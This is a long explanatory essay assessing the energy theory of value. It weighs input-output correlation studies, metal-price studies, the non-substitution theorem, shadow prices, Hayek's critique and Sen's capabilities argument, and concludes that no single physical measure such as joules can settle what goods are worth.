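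Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, divided the economy into 87 sectors, including households and government. They treated households as selling labour to the other sectors and buying consumer goods, and government as selling its services in return for taxes. They counted fossil fuels, hydropower and nuclear energy but not sunlight, and did the calculation for 1963, 1967 and 1972. Three industries at first had negative energy, so they merged them into other sectors. One of the three was broadcasting, which consumed its entire output itself according to the official tables.

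They then tested how well a straight line fit the relationship between each sector's embodied energy and its dollar output. For 1967, the line accounted for 98% of the variation across all 87 sectors (R² = 0.98). Households and government are large enough to dominate this figure, and without them R² fell to 0.87. The results for the other two years were almost the same.

Herendeen originally objected that every industry pays wages, often 30 to 50 percent of its costs. Treating labour as a product with its own embodied energy therefore gives every industry a large input in common, which should make them look alike. To test this, Costanza and Herendeen replaced the actual wages with invented ones and ran the 1967 figures again.

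| How labour entered the calculation | R² across 85 industries |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.39 |
| Actual wages | 0.87 |
| Proportional to value added (wages, taxes and profits) | 0.83 |
| Proportional to total inputs | 0.46 |
| Reversed, so that high-wage industries got low wages | 0.01 |

If any large amount of labour could produce the fit, the last two rows should look like the second. They don't, and the paper concluded that the correlation was real. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the method assigns the same energy to every dollar of wages, and wages are also a large part of what each industry's products sell for, so wages appear on both sides of the comparison. The high figure for value added, itself a large part of the price, is what one would expect if this overlap produced much of the correlation. In the steel example, if steel and machines happened to sell for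 the same price, assigning energy to the machine builders' wages would turn a poor fit into a perfect one.

Part of the result is a discovery about American industry that could have turned out otherwise. Herendeen had proved that in this kind of model every product has the same energy per dollar exactly when each industry's direct energy use is proportional to the income it has left after paying for materials, wages and taxes. That remainder is mostly profit, interest and rent. He and Costanza found that direct energy use and the remainder correlated fairly well, presumably because industries with a lot of expensive equipment also burn a lot of fuel.

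The R² figures also make the match look closer than it is, because they compare totals. Large industries have both more sales and more embodied energy, just as large cities have both more dentists and more dogs. Size can't explain the whole match, because the fit was so poor without labour. But a better test of the claim that price equals a constant times energy is whether each dollar of output contains the same energy. In 1967, even with labour and government included, energy per dollar varied seventeenfold, from about 33 MJ in real estate to about 560 MJ in paving materials.

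The results also depended on where energy was counted as entering the economy. When it was counted at the coal mine and the oil well, a dollar's worth of coal carried over forty times as much energy as a dollar's worth of labour, and R² for the 85 industries dropped to 0.25. The better results came from assigning the energy to whoever burned the fuel. This is a defensible reading of embodied energy, since a mine doesn't use up the coal it sells. But it means the theory works best when fuels, the products closest to pure energy, aren't counted as containing that energy.

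Costanza and Herendeen claimed only that embodied energy predicts value for large groups of goods. They compared it to the gas laws, which describe a roomful of air but not the path of one molecule. Their paper therefore offers little support for putting an energy price on a particular pair of shoes.

### Metals

Pure metals look like a fairer test, because a kilogram of copper is much the same whoever makes it. Slesser was impressed by work from W. G. Phillips and D. P. Edwards, who predicted prices on the London Metal Exchange from the minimum energy needed to extract each metal from ore of the current average grade. He attributed the fit to mining companies using roughly similar amounts of labour and capital, which leaves energy as the main thing that differs. If so, the fit reflects conditions in mining and will not extend to services such as haircuts.

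In *Physical energy cost serves as the "invisible hand" governing economic valuation* (2023, first published in a journal in 2008), Liu, Koerwer and colleagues collected American prices for 65 purified elements from 1959 to 1998. They first calculated the minimum energy needed to concentrate each element from its average level in the earth's crust, and found that its correlation with the logarithm of price was 0.53, an R² of only about 0.28. They then added the energy needed to break the element's chemical bonds. Because industry concentrates ores much less efficiently than it breaks bonds, they weighted the concentration energy 13 times as heavily as the bond energy, and the correlation rose above 0.80. An energy analysis of copper had suggested a ratio of roughly ten, so 13 is plausible, but they chose it for this purpose and did not measure it for each metal.

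The logarithm is a bigger problem for the energy theory of value, which predicts that price doubles when energy does. In this study, each fixed addition of energy multiplies the price by the same factor. The formula for the energy needed to concentrate an element is RT ln(c₁/c₀), where c₁ and c₀ are its concentrations when pure and in the crust, T is the temperature and R is a constant of physics. At room temperature, an element that is ten times rarer takes only about 5.6 kilojoules more per mole, however rare it was to begin with. The first part of the energy measure is therefore the logarithm of rarity, and any plausible theory of prices would predict that rare metals cost more. Real mines dig and crush about ten times as much rock when the ore is ten times poorer, so their fuel use might follow prices more closely, but Liu and colleagues did not measure it.

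### Two explanations

Spending on energy is typically less than a tenth of total costs, so economists who accept some correlation between prices and embodied energy still have to explain it. Leiva (2018), in *Why are prices proportional to embodied energies?*, cites the metals study and a 2013 study of materials by Timothy Gutowski and colleagues as evidence that the two are roughly proportional. He then tries to derive this from ordinary economic assumptions. He argues that people can get what they want only by rearranging matter, which they can do only by transferring energy, using "prime movers" such as workers and engines.

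In his model, the price of a good, measured in joules, reflects the energy used directly to make one more of it plus the energy surplus that the prime movers (workers and engines) could have brought in by doing something else. The scarcer the prime movers are, the larger that forgone surplus is. Embodied energy also includes the energy used directly, but it adds the energy once spent on building the prime movers instead of the forgone surplus. Price and embodied energy therefore tend to move together, with a gap that depends on how scarce the prime movers are.

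This gap can be large. Suppose two products each take 5 GJ directly and 1 GJ for building the equipment, so both have an embodied energy of 6 GJ. If the equipment for one is plentiful and has a scarcity cost of 1 GJ, while the equipment for the other is in great demand and has a scarcity cost of 20 GJ, their prices will be in the ratio of 6 to 25. The model allows this. Leiva has shown why a loose relationship between embodied energy and price is unsurprising, but not why the two should be proportional. He also assumes that all energy can be assigned to particular goods, without addressing the sheep example.

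He says clearly that this is not an energy theory of value, because the costs in his model depend on what people want and how patient they are. It might be fairer to say that he uses joules as a unit of account for opportunity cost (the value of what people give up to get something), and that loaves of bread could serve as the unit instead.

The Swedish anthropologist Alf Hornborg observes the opposite, that price rises as usable energy, or exergy, is spent. Ore and coal contain more of it than the machine made from them, yet the machine sells for more. In his view, this helps rich industrial regions at the expense of those that supply them, because a factory can use its earnings to buy more fuel and ore than it used. He argues that the exchange looks fair because both sides agreed on the price.

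His claim contradicts the idea that a good's price reflects the usable energy it still contains. It is consistent with a correlation between price and embodied energy, because the energy embodied in a machine is energy that somebody has already used. As a general rule about prices, it is no better than Costanza's. A baker who leaves bread in the oven for another hour uses more energy but burns the bread, which makes it worth less.

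### What a strong correlation could show

If better data one day showed a nearly perfect fit between the prices of individual goods and the energy in them, researchers could estimate a product's energy from its price, but they still wouldn't know which determined the other. When the price of gold rises, mining companies find it worthwhile to dig poorer ore, which takes more energy per gram. Bitcoin miners respond to prices in much the same way. Liu and colleagues describe the reverse process, in which an unusually high price attracts competitors and better technology until it falls back towards the energy cost. Both processes can happen in the same market, and a correlation can't separate them.

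A good fit between energy and prices in today's economy would not justify the Technocrats' energy-based charges either. Buyers and sellers adjust today's prices to shortages and changing tastes. A planner who fixed prices by energy would remove the adjustment that had helped produce the fit.

### Slesser's more modest case

Slesser thought critics had confused energy analysis with the theories of Odum and others. He wrote that an energy theory of value would be as fallacious as a labour theory, because any product can be traced back to both energy and human decisions, and neither can be reduced to the other. He conceded that money sums up the relevant facts extremely well for choices about the present, but he wanted energy figures as a supplement, mainly for questions about the distant future, where prices are guesses.

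Slesser's best example is ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser. Its chemistry sets a minimum of about 17.5 MJ per kilogram on the energy needed to make it, so a chart of the energy used levels off. No price series shows this minimum. Ammonia's relative price had fallen so steadily since the early twentieth century that it made almost a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and extending the line would suggest that ammonia would one day cost next to nothing. The practical limit on energy use is less certain. Slesser cites a finding that progress had stopped at about 2.5 times the minimum, but the large modern plant in his own worked example needed 35 MJ per kilogram, twice the minimum.

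He made a similar argument about insulating houses. A standard financial calculation depends on future fuel prices and on the discount rate, the percentage by which the analyst reduces the value of a saving for each year it is delayed. For the Scottish council house, this calculation showed a small advantage for better insulation, which became firm only if fuel prices rose. The energy calculation showed a very large advantage and needed no price forecast. But it valued a joule saved in fifty years the same as a joule saved now, and it ignored what else the tenants or the council might have done with the money.

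Slesser admitted that nobody had yet done a historical study showing that energy analysis would have led to a better decision. But he was confident that it would predict relative prices in the far future better than money could. His treatment of shale oil shows the risk of such predictions. In 1972 analysts expected oil from Colorado shale to become profitable once ordinary oil reached $11 a barrel. After the oil crisis they raised the figure to $18, and then higher. Slesser pointed out that extracting shale oil takes a lot of energy, so its costs rise with the price of oil. He concluded that without tax advantages it would stay uneconomic at any oil price.

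The first half of this is insightful, but the conclusion doesn't follow. By his figures, shale delivered 0.83 units of net energy for each unit of fuel. Suppose the energy a producer buys costs as much per unit as oil, and labour, equipment and everything else come to $15 a barrel. A producer who sells at price p then has 0.83p left after paying for energy, and needs a price of about $18 to cover the $15. At $30, the same producer would make roughly $10 a barrel. The net energy figure explains why the break-even price is $18 rather than $15, but estimating the $15 requires knowing what workers and equipment cost.

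## Why does one scarce input not settle what goods are worth?

The shale producer's $15 a barrel for workers and equipment would fit an energy theory of value if those costs could also be reduced to energy. Workers need food and heating, and equipment is made of smelted steel, so an energy theorist can hope to trace every cost back to energy. Economists have worked out the strict conditions under which this would succeed. Where they hold, prices are proportional to energy, and anyone could calculate them without knowing what people want.

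### When energy would set prices

In the earlier example, the steel mill and the machine works needed fuel and each other's products. Suppose these are their only costs, fuel sells for w euros per GJ, and competition keeps each price down to cost. Steel then costs 8.8w plus a fifth of the price of a machine, and a machine costs w plus half the price of steel. These are the old energy equations with the fuel multiplied by w, so each good's price is w times the energy needed to make it, which is 10w for steel and 6w for a machine.

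A rush of orders for machines would not change this, as the American economist Paul Samuelson and the Romanian-born economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen independently proved in 1949. Suppose a machine works could save steel by using 4 GJ of fuel and only 0.3 units of steel per machine. Each machine would then take 7 GJ in total instead of 6. Since every cost is ultimately a fuel cost, the recipe with the lowest total stays the cheapest however many machines people order. Manufacturers could substitute fuel for steel but would never have a reason to. Economists call this result the non-substitution theorem.

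In *Samuelson and the Non-Substitution Theorem*, Akhabbar (2013) sets out the conditions the theorem requires. The economy must have only one primary input, meaning one that nobody produces. Each process must make a single product, and doubling all the inputs must double the output. Under these conditions, demand determines how much steel people make but doesn't affect what it costs.

Energy analysts have used much the same list. Hannon, Costanza and Herendeen (1986), in *Measures of Energy Cost and Value in Ecosystems*, asked when energy costs could serve as prices in an ecosystem, and planned to test their ideas on one-litre aquatic ecosystems with light as the only input. Such ecosystems suit an energy theory of value because the experimenters can keep out all other inputs.

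### Sheep, copper and whisky

The rule about single products doesn't hold for a sheep farm, which produces both mutton and wool. Even if the farm's only cost were the 90 GJ it used in the earlier example, competition would require only that the mutton and wool together bring in 90w. Mutton could be nearly free and wool expensive, or the reverse, depending on how much people want each. Akhabbar reports that Samuelson made this point about venison and deerskin, and wondered why Adam Smith and David Ricardo had not worried about it.

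Hannon and colleagues prove that two standard ways of dividing the energy between mutton and wool give the same answer if the analyst weights each by the energy it embodies. But this resolves the problem only by assuming that energy is the right weight for combining them, which was the original question.

Doubling the inputs also doesn't double the output where people use the best land or ore first. Suppose a country can mine its first 10 tonnes of copper using 50 GJ each, but needs 100 GJ for each additional tonne. The price per tonne has to cover 50 GJ if people want 8 tonnes, but 100 GJ if they want 15, because nobody will mine the poorer ore for less. At 15 tonnes, the industry would use an average of about 67 GJ per tonne, which matches neither price.

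Prices also depend on how long goods take to produce. Two barrels of whisky may take the same energy to distil, but if one is sold at once and the other ages for twelve years, at 5 percent interest the aged barrel has to sell for about 80 percent more, before counting warehouse costs. Hannon and colleagues acknowledge that costs equal prices only after an adjustment of this kind. They avoid the adjustment by assuming that wear and better technology exactly cancel the interest, which is very unlikely.

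The condition that there is only one primary input fails most badly. Land, ores, fresh water and people's time are all scarce, and Kuga, in *The Non-Substitution Theorem*, notes that the fixed recipes no longer follow once there is more than one such input. If many people take up a food that needs a lot of land, land becomes more expensive relative to energy, and farmers switch to methods that save land by using more fuel. Energy may not even be one input, because lukewarm water can't be cheaply turned back into electricity. *Energy and Economic Theory* points out that forms of energy behave like a single good only when they can be cheaply converted into each other, as with iron in different shapes.

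Copper is scarce, and more sunlight will not increase the amount of it on earth. Energy theorists reply that sunlight must be the one true primary input because it is almost the only thing that reaches the earth from outside, but an input can be scarce without coming from outside.

### Surplus electricity and surplus bread

Another argument for singling out energy is that it produces the surplus on which an economy lives. Marxists had long said this of labour, and Podolinsky had hoped to reconcile their view with physics. In the 1960s and 1970s the economists Nobuo Okishio and Michio Morishima proved that profits are positive exactly when workers are exploited, meaning that the goods workers live on take less labour to make than the workers perform. Many readers concluded that profit comes from labour. In the early 1980s John Roemer, and separately Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, showed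 that the same reasoning works for other goods.

In an example economy, a loaf of bread takes half an hour of work and 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, and a kilowatt-hour takes a tenth of an hour of work. Workers eat one loaf for every hour they work. A loaf takes 0.6 hours of work in total, including the work of producing the electricity, so it takes 0.6 hours of work to sustain each hour worked. Marx called the other 0.4 hours surplus labour.

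We can count in electricity just as easily. A loaf takes 1 kilowatt-hour directly, plus half an hour of work, which uses up half a loaf. If a loaf takes x kilowatt-hours altogether, then x = 1 + 0.5x, so x = 2. Making a kilowatt-hour takes a tenth of an hour of work, which uses up a tenth of a loaf, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours. By the same definition, electricity is exploited too, and more severely than the workers. A loaf likewise takes only 0.6 loaves to make, so one could equally conclude that all profit comes from bread.

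Now suppose the workers need 1.8 loaves an hour. Producing an hour of work then takes 1.08 hours of work, producing a loaf takes 1.08 loaves, and producing a kilowatt-hour takes 1.8 kilowatt-hours. The three surpluses disappear together because they all measured the same fact, that the economy used to produce more than it consumed.

Veneziani and Yoshihara (2009), in *Exploitation and productiveness*, give a careful version of the theorem. It covers only basic commodities, those that every product needs directly or indirectly, so it need not hold for perfume. Energy is certainly basic, which is usually what people mean when they call it special, but labour and bread are also basic in the example. They also answer Tadasu Matsuo, who had constructed an economy in which another good was exploited and labour was not. Matsuo's workers consume twice as much as they could produce, so his economy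 could not keep going.

The theorem is about profits, but the prices that energy analysts calculate have the same symmetry. Hannon and colleagues concede that an economy with several non-produced inputs has several possible sets of positive prices, one for each input. An analyst could calculate the land or fresh water embodied in every product as rigorously as the energy.

Gintis and Bowles (1981), in *Structure and Practice in the Labor Theory of Value*, still considered the labour theory indispensable because they thought labour was not just another commodity. For example, an employer who has paid for an hour of work still has to get the worker to do it. An energy theorist can't use this defence, because energy, unlike a worker, doesn't need to be motivated.

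### What one more unit is worth

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who had been helping a plywood trust divide its work among different machines, found a way to value several scarce inputs at once. He first called these values "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations", according to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel Prize with him. Economists now call them shadow prices. An input's shadow price is how much one more unit of it would improve the objective.

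Suppose a society makes two goods, P and Q. A unit of either takes 2 units of energy, but a unit of P takes 1 unit of land and a unit of Q takes 3. People value a unit of P at 3 and a unit of Q at 5, and the society has 100 units of energy and 90 of land. If it made only P, it would run out of energy after 50 units, leaving 40 units of land idle, and the output would be worth 150. If it made only Q, it would run out of land after 30 units, leaving 40 units of energy idle, and the output would also be worth 150. The best plan is to make 30 P and 20 Q, which uses all the energy and land and produces output worth 190.

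One more unit of energy would shift the best plan to 30.75 P and 19.75 Q, while one more unit of land would shift it to 29.5 P and 20.5 Q. Either plan is worth 191, so both shadow prices are 1. At these prices, the inputs for a unit of P cost 2 + 1 = 3 and those for a unit of Q cost 2 + 3 = 5, which is what people think the goods are worth.

Energy accounts would list both goods at 2 units of energy each. The best plan and a plan to make 50 P both use 100 units of energy to make 50 goods, so an accountant who looked only at energy could not tell them apart, even though the best plan's output is worth 190 and the other's is worth 150.

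The shadow price of energy is not a fixed property of energy either. It changes with the amount available, while the land stays at 90 units:

| Energy available | Best plan | Total value | Shadow price of energy | Shadow price of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 Q | 125 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 P and 20 Q | 190 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 90 P | 270 | 0 | 3 |

With 50 units of energy, some land lies idle and energy is the only scarce input. Both goods would then cost 5, in line with an energy theory of value, but P is worth only 3, so nobody makes it. With 200 units, some energy is left over, so another joule is worth nothing. This is a problem for the view that energy will become both abundant and the measure of all value.

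Shadow prices also depend on tastes, so an engineer could not work them out by inspecting the power station. If people came to value P at 4 instead of 3, the best plan for 100 units of energy would stay the same, but the shadow price of energy would rise to 1.75 and that of land would fall to 0.5.

### Mises and Hayek

The example adapts one that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises used in 1920 against accounting in hours of labour. His goods P and Q each took ten hours in total, but P used more of a raw material, so labour accounts would treat them as equal even though P was worth more. Mises went much further, concluding that if the state owned all factories and raw materials, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices and planners could not tell whether a project was worth what it used up.

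Kantorovich's method shows that this conclusion was logically too strong. It calculates valuations without a market in land or energy. These valuations don't belong to either side of the political argument, and in 1951 Koopmans presented the study of efficient production as useful to what he called the "grand debate" between private enterprise and central direction. But the calculation requires the recipes, the stocks and the values 3 and 5 as inputs.

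Friedrich Hayek, a younger colleague of Mises, concentrated on where such numbers come from. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagined tin becoming scarcer somewhere in the world. Users of tin see its price rise and use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The people who do know are scattered, and much of what they know concerns a particular machine or customer and never reaches a statistical office. A faster computer would solve the example with P and Q sooner, but it could not account for a flooded field unless someone reported the flood or a sensor detected it.

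For Hayek, then, a price is a signal, and treating it as a goal would be a mistake. A high price of tin gives people a reason to look for more or use less, but it doesn't show that the economy has succeeded. The same is true of shadow prices. In the example, the objective is the total value of P and Q. A planner who instead tried to raise the shadow price of energy could do it by destroying half the energy, which would lower that total.

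In essays from the early 1940s, Hayek also attacked what he called social "energetics", with Ostwald, Solvay and Soddy among his targets. He thought they had applied engineers' habits to a subject those habits did not suit. Whether an object is a tool or a medicine depends on what people believe about it and plan to do with it, not on its physical properties alone. He was unfair to Soddy, who wanted shops to go on setting prices. But he shrewdly observed that the method engineers consider technically best is often the one that would make sense if capital were unlimited and interest were zero. Slesser's calculation for the Scottish council house fits this description, because it valued a joule saved in fifty years the same as one saved now.

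### The critics of the 1970s

When energy accounting came back after the oil crisis, economists repeated the argument about land, usually with less mathematics. According to Slesser, Koopmans concluded that the obsession with energy hid the fact that people care just as much about other scarce resources, such as land, water or copper. Slesser, who suspected economists of defending their territory, took the critics' main charges to be that energy analysis was less useful for policy than economics and, at worst, was a theory of value with a single parameter. *The economics of energy analysis* (Webb and Pearce, 1975) was among the early criticisms, and Frank Alessio took up the charge about value in *The Energy Journal* in 1981.

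In *Net Energy Analysis Theoretical and Methodological Considerations*, Huettner (1976) concluded that values calculated from net energy gave decision makers little useful information. But he also argued that nature's services can deserve a positive value even when supply exceeds demand, and he wanted economists to learn from ecologists and energy analysts.

Energy economist Joel Darmstadter made the most practical version of this argument in a 1975 conference paper, the basis of Resources' *Energy accounting vs the market*. An energy accountant choosing between buses and a new railway would pick whichever carries passengers further per unit of energy. By the same standard, city flats are better than suburban houses, but people also care about open space, crime and air pollution. Owners of frost-free refrigerators knowingly pay more for electricity to avoid the chore of defrosting. Darmstadter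 agreed that people wasted energy, and blamed faulty prices. Drivers paid nothing for the damage their exhaust did, and the government held some natural gas prices far below the market level. He wanted to keep using prices but correct them, for example with petrol taxes, because a price can include all costs, not just energy.

Georgescu-Roegen's objection is the hardest for energy theorists to dismiss, because he had spent years urging economists to take physics seriously. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), he attacked the "energetic dogma" that only energy matters. He argued that "matter matters, too", because things like tyres and coins wear away into dust that nobody can gather up again. He even proposed a new law of physics, under which complete recycling is impossible however much energy is available. Many scientists reject this, since nothing in thermodynamics prevents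 people from collecting scattered atoms if they have enough energy. But even without such a law, collecting the dust would also take machines, land and time, so unlimited energy would not make copper free.

Georgescu-Roegen applied the same thought to solar power. Sunlight is plentiful, but a solar technology can support itself only if its collectors provide enough energy to build and maintain their own replacements. The economist Kozo Mayumi developed this argument and added a similar one about land. When British ironmasters replaced charcoal with coal, they needed less forest. Mayumi considers this a temporary release, made possible by fuel that took hundreds of millions of years to form. He may be too pessimistic about what will replace coal, but his history illustrates shadow prices well, since cheap coal made woodland less scarce.

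Ecological economists who followed Georgescu-Roegen did not generally want to price goods in joules either. Herman Daly, in *Thermodynamic and Economic Concepts as Related to Resource-Use Policies*, complained that many mainstream economists thought otherwise. The entropy law, under which usable energy runs down, does not imply an energy theory of value.

### "There is no substitute for energy"

Charles Hall (2001) and his co-authors, biophysical economists who study economies as physical systems, argue in reply that conventional economics deals with markets and choices, but wealth has to be produced before people can exchange it, and production is a matter for natural science. Slesser adds that energy has no substitute and is the only resource, apart from time, that people cannot recycle. Time is an important exception, because it is a second primary input by his own account and the one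 that mill owners saved with the power loom.

Christensen (1989), in *Historical Roots for Ecological Economics*, makes the better argument that machines, materials and energy work only together. Standard theory since the 1890s has usually credited each input with a separate contribution to output, which implies that a factory could make more cloth from the same cotton by adding machines. Nassau Senior had already written in 1836 that doubling the labour and capital in cotton manufacturing would hardly increase output without more raw cotton. Stanley Jevons left fuel out of his theory of capital, even though he had written a famous book about Britain's dependence on coal a few years earlier.

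This criticism exposes a weakness in the usual argument that energy can't matter much because it makes up less than a tenth of costs. A shadow price is the value of one more unit, and can badly understate the value of the whole supply. In the example with P and Q, 100 units of energy at a price of 1 seem to be worth 100, but without any energy the society would make nothing and lose all 190. Energy's small share of costs should therefore not reassure a government worried about a sudden cut in oil or gas. But the society would also lose all 190 without land, which seems to be worth only 90 at its price. Energy is therefore not the only indispensable input, and being indispensable doesn't determine the price of a good such as a coat.

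Nothing can replace energy as a whole, but people can replace some of it in many ways. A household, for example, can burn less gas by insulating the roof. Gerking and Schulze, in *Energy Scarcity*, describe a debate over whether energy is essential, and much of the disagreement goes away once people specify whether they mean the last tenth of the supply or all of it.

The other half of the biophysical reply is that market prices do not count depletion properly. Nordhaus (1973) chose energy as a test of how well markets handle scarcity partly because nobody can reuse burned fuel. In principle, prices can reflect depletion. An owner who makes $40 on a barrel of oil today, but expects to make $80 in ten years, will leave it in the ground if the interest rate is 5 percent, because $40 in the bank would grow to only about $65. Owners who reason this way reduce supply now and raise today's price.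 *Economics of Energy*, a survey article, calls this increase a rent, or opportunity cost, and notes that energy prices leave out environmental damage such as climate change.

The owners can guess wrong, or pump quickly because they fear a new government will seize the field. Interest causes a deeper problem. At 5 percent, a benefit of $1,000 to someone a century from now counts for less than $8 today, and that person can't bid for the oil. Martinez-Alier's complaint about coal prices therefore applies to oil too. How much the needs of later generations should count is a moral question, and a market rate of interest is a poor way to settle it.

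An energy unit does not settle how to weigh future needs against present ones. Giving a joule the same weight in every century is itself a moral choice, and it does nothing to preserve soil or fish for future users. It would not even protect oil, because a charge per joule would fall equally on electricity from oil and electricity from sunlight, although using today's sunlight leaves no less of it for tomorrow. Someone who believes that oil is too cheap can tax it or limit how much companies extract.

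## What does a physical total leave out about people?

If a government limits how much oil companies extract, somebody still has to decide who gets the oil and what they use it for. An energy figure is little help with this, because a litre of diesel contains about 36 megajoules whether it goes into an ambulance or a motor yacht.

### Calories and dinner

People need a certain amount of energy from food, so food ought to be a favourable case for energy accounting. Half a kilogram of sugar contains about 2,000 kilocalories, roughly what an adult needs in a day, but anyone who tried to live on it would become ill. Slightly more than half a kilogram of dried lentils contains the same energy and plenty of protein. Sailors on long voyages used to get scurvy on rations with enough calories, because ship's biscuit and salt meat contain almost no vitamin C.

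The energy it takes to produce food is no better a guide to its value. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s found that modern farming had become less productive in energy terms, but Martinez-Alier did not want energy return as the new standard of efficiency. He pointed out that people often value farm products for their protein or vitamins, or because they enjoy them. A cup of black coffee contains about two kilocalories, but hardly anyone who wants coffee would accept two kilocalories of cabbage instead.

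A planner could add minimum amounts of protein and vitamin C to the plan. This would prevent scurvy, but the planner would have to learn about nutrition first. A table of minimum amounts also has no obvious place for coffee, which people want but don't need.

In *Opening up energy* (2025), the researcher Larry Lohmann objects to the idea of energy as one interchangeable resource. Before 1800, he notes, almost nobody would have thought that a horse turning a treadmill and a coal fire heating a lime kiln were doing the same thing. Physicists and engineers later worked out how much heat corresponds to how much motion or electricity, and in Lohmann's view this work was closely connected to factory owners' efforts to get more out of their workers. He contrasts the many "little-e" energies that communities live on, such as firewood from common land or an undammed stream, with "Big-E" Energy, a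 single resource that is always scarce. Officials who think in terms of Big-E Energy see an undammed river as a wasted resource. He adds that distributing modern energy more widely may make things less just for people who do not want it.

Lohmann goes too far when he concludes that injustice is built into modern energy itself. Measuring a river's flow doesn't force anyone to dam it, and a common unit is useful outside industry too. A patient with an oxygen machine at home needs to know how many kilowatt-hours a battery must hold to last through a power cut. But Lohmann is right that it is dangerous to treat the total as a reason to act. A dam adds the same number of kilowatt-hours whether or not people lived off the river, so an official who looks only at that number has no reason to check whether they did.

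### Thirty kilowatt-hours each

Suppose Nina and Paul live in identical flats, work in the same office and each receive 30 kilowatt-hours a day. Nina cycles to work. Paul has a lung disease and uses an oxygen machine that draws about 350 watts day and night. He keeps his flat warmer because he can't move around much, and he gets to work in an adapted electric van.

| Daily use in kilowatt-hours | Nina | Paul |
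|---|---|---|
| Heating, cooking and lighting | 10 | 14 |
| Oxygen machine | 0 | 8 |
| Getting to work | 0 | 8 |
| Left over | 20 | 0 |

Nina and Paul are equal in the energy accounts, as they would be under the Technocrats' equal certificates. But Nina can visit her sister or fire a pottery kiln after work, while Paul has used his whole ration to get through the working day.

The economist Amartya Sen made this point about goods in general in *Equality of What?* (1979), using the example of a disabled person. He was mainly criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who judged how well off people are by their share of things everyone is presumed to want, such as income and opportunities. Sen thought this confused good things with what they do for people. He proposed looking at "basic capabilities", meaning what a person is able to do, such as move about, eat properly or take part in the life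 of the community.

Rawls worried that hard cases distract us by making us pity people whose lives are distant from our own. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that ordinary people also differ in how much they can do with the same goods, because of their health, climate, working conditions and body size. A family in Oslo, for example, needs far more energy than one in Lagos to keep warm in January.

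The planners could raise Paul's ration to 50 kilowatt-hours, but they would have to know about his lungs to see why he needs it, and the energy accounts record only how much he used. More energy may not be the best help. If Paul could move to a flat next door to the office, he would save the 8 kilowatt-hours he uses on the van.

Asking Paul how satisfied he is would not show whether he has a claim to help. Sen imagines a disabled person who is as content as anyone else because he is cheerful by nature or has learned to expect little. If we think this person still has a claim to help with getting around, the reason can't be that he is unhappy.

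### One total, many divisions

A supply of 3,000 kilowatt-hours a day could give 100 people 30 each, or give one person 2,901 and the other 99 one each. The total and the average are the same in both cases. Martinez-Alier observes that differences this large occur only among humans, since a dog can cross the Atlantic by Concorde, using a great deal of fuel, only if a human arranges it.

In 1902, the physicist Leopold Pfaundler estimated how many people the earth could support. He wanted to reserve the term "energy crisis" for situations where some people cannot get the 1,500 to 2,000 kilocalories a day they need to live. According to Martinez-Alier, he blamed such crises on bad social organisation, mainly borders that stop people from moving, rather than on natural scarcity. By this definition, a country could have an energy crisis in a year of record energy production.

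Replacing energy with a total of human well-being would not solve the problem. Suppose two people share 60 kilowatt-hours. Each doubling of the first person's share adds two points to her well-being. The second person has a disability, and each doubling of his share adds only one point to his. Total well-being is highest when she gets 40 kilowatt-hours and he gets 20, so he receives less energy and also benefits less from it. Sen said that this doesn't happen in every case. Paul's first few kilowatt-hours keep him breathing, so a planner who maximised total well-being might well give him more than Nina. But maximising the total works against anyone whom extra resources help only a little.

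Sen also objected to the opposite rule, which always puts the worst-off person first. It would let a tiny gain for that person outweigh large losses to a million people who are slightly better off.

### Values without a common scale

A better formula might count needs as well as joules and give extra weight to people who have little. Some philosophers doubt that any formula could be complete, because they think some values can't be measured on a common scale.

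The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable if no unit can measure the value of both, the way kilograms measure the mass of both a hammer and a goose. They are incomparable if no comparison holds between them, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. There may be no unit for the value of both a new car and a donation to Oxfam, but the donation could be morally better.

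A well-known argument against a common scale starts from a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* attributes the example to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as one more day of holiday a year, would make it better than the musical one. Many people think it would not, whereas one extra joule on either side would break a tie between options measured only in energy.

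Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Some think one career may be better even though we can't tell which. John Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Chang thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. But even if everything could be ranked on one scale, there would be no reason to expect the scale to be joules, since the person choosing a career isn't trying to work out how much energy each one uses.

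In *Life Beyond Capital*, the philosopher John O'Neill retells a joke about the actress Zsa Zsa Gabor to explain why some losses resist measurement. Gabor says she can keep her husband young and healthy almost forever by getting a new one every five years. The joke works because we expect people to value a particular husband, not whoever fills the role. O'Neill notes that we usually value energy sources for the role they fill. Someone who wants a warm room loses nothing when wind power replaces coal, which is why joules are useful for comparing two ways of heating the same room.

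Homes and landscapes are often like husbands in that an equivalent can't replace them. O'Neill quotes a villager from the Narmada valley in India, where a dam threatened to flood the land. The villager asked how the state would compensate people for their river, their gods and their kin, and wrote, "What is the price of this?" Fields elsewhere with the same yield would not be the ones that the villagers' ancestors had cleared. O'Neill accepts that other people's vital needs might sometimes justify a development, but denies that a gain somewhere else cancels the loss.

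Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) conclude in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* that neither money nor energy can serve as the single measure of value. They think people can still choose rationally by using judgement.

People trade such things off every day, but Beckerman and Pasek (1997) argue in *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation* that a choice doesn't prove there was a common scale behind it. Someone can judge Picasso a better painter than Klee without having a unit of artistic merit. Likewise, a council can spend its last million on a clinic instead of saving an old wood without first valuing the wood at less than a million. If the council's choices are consistent enough, an economist could assign numbers that fit them, but those numbers would summarise decisions already made, so the council couldn't have used them to decide.

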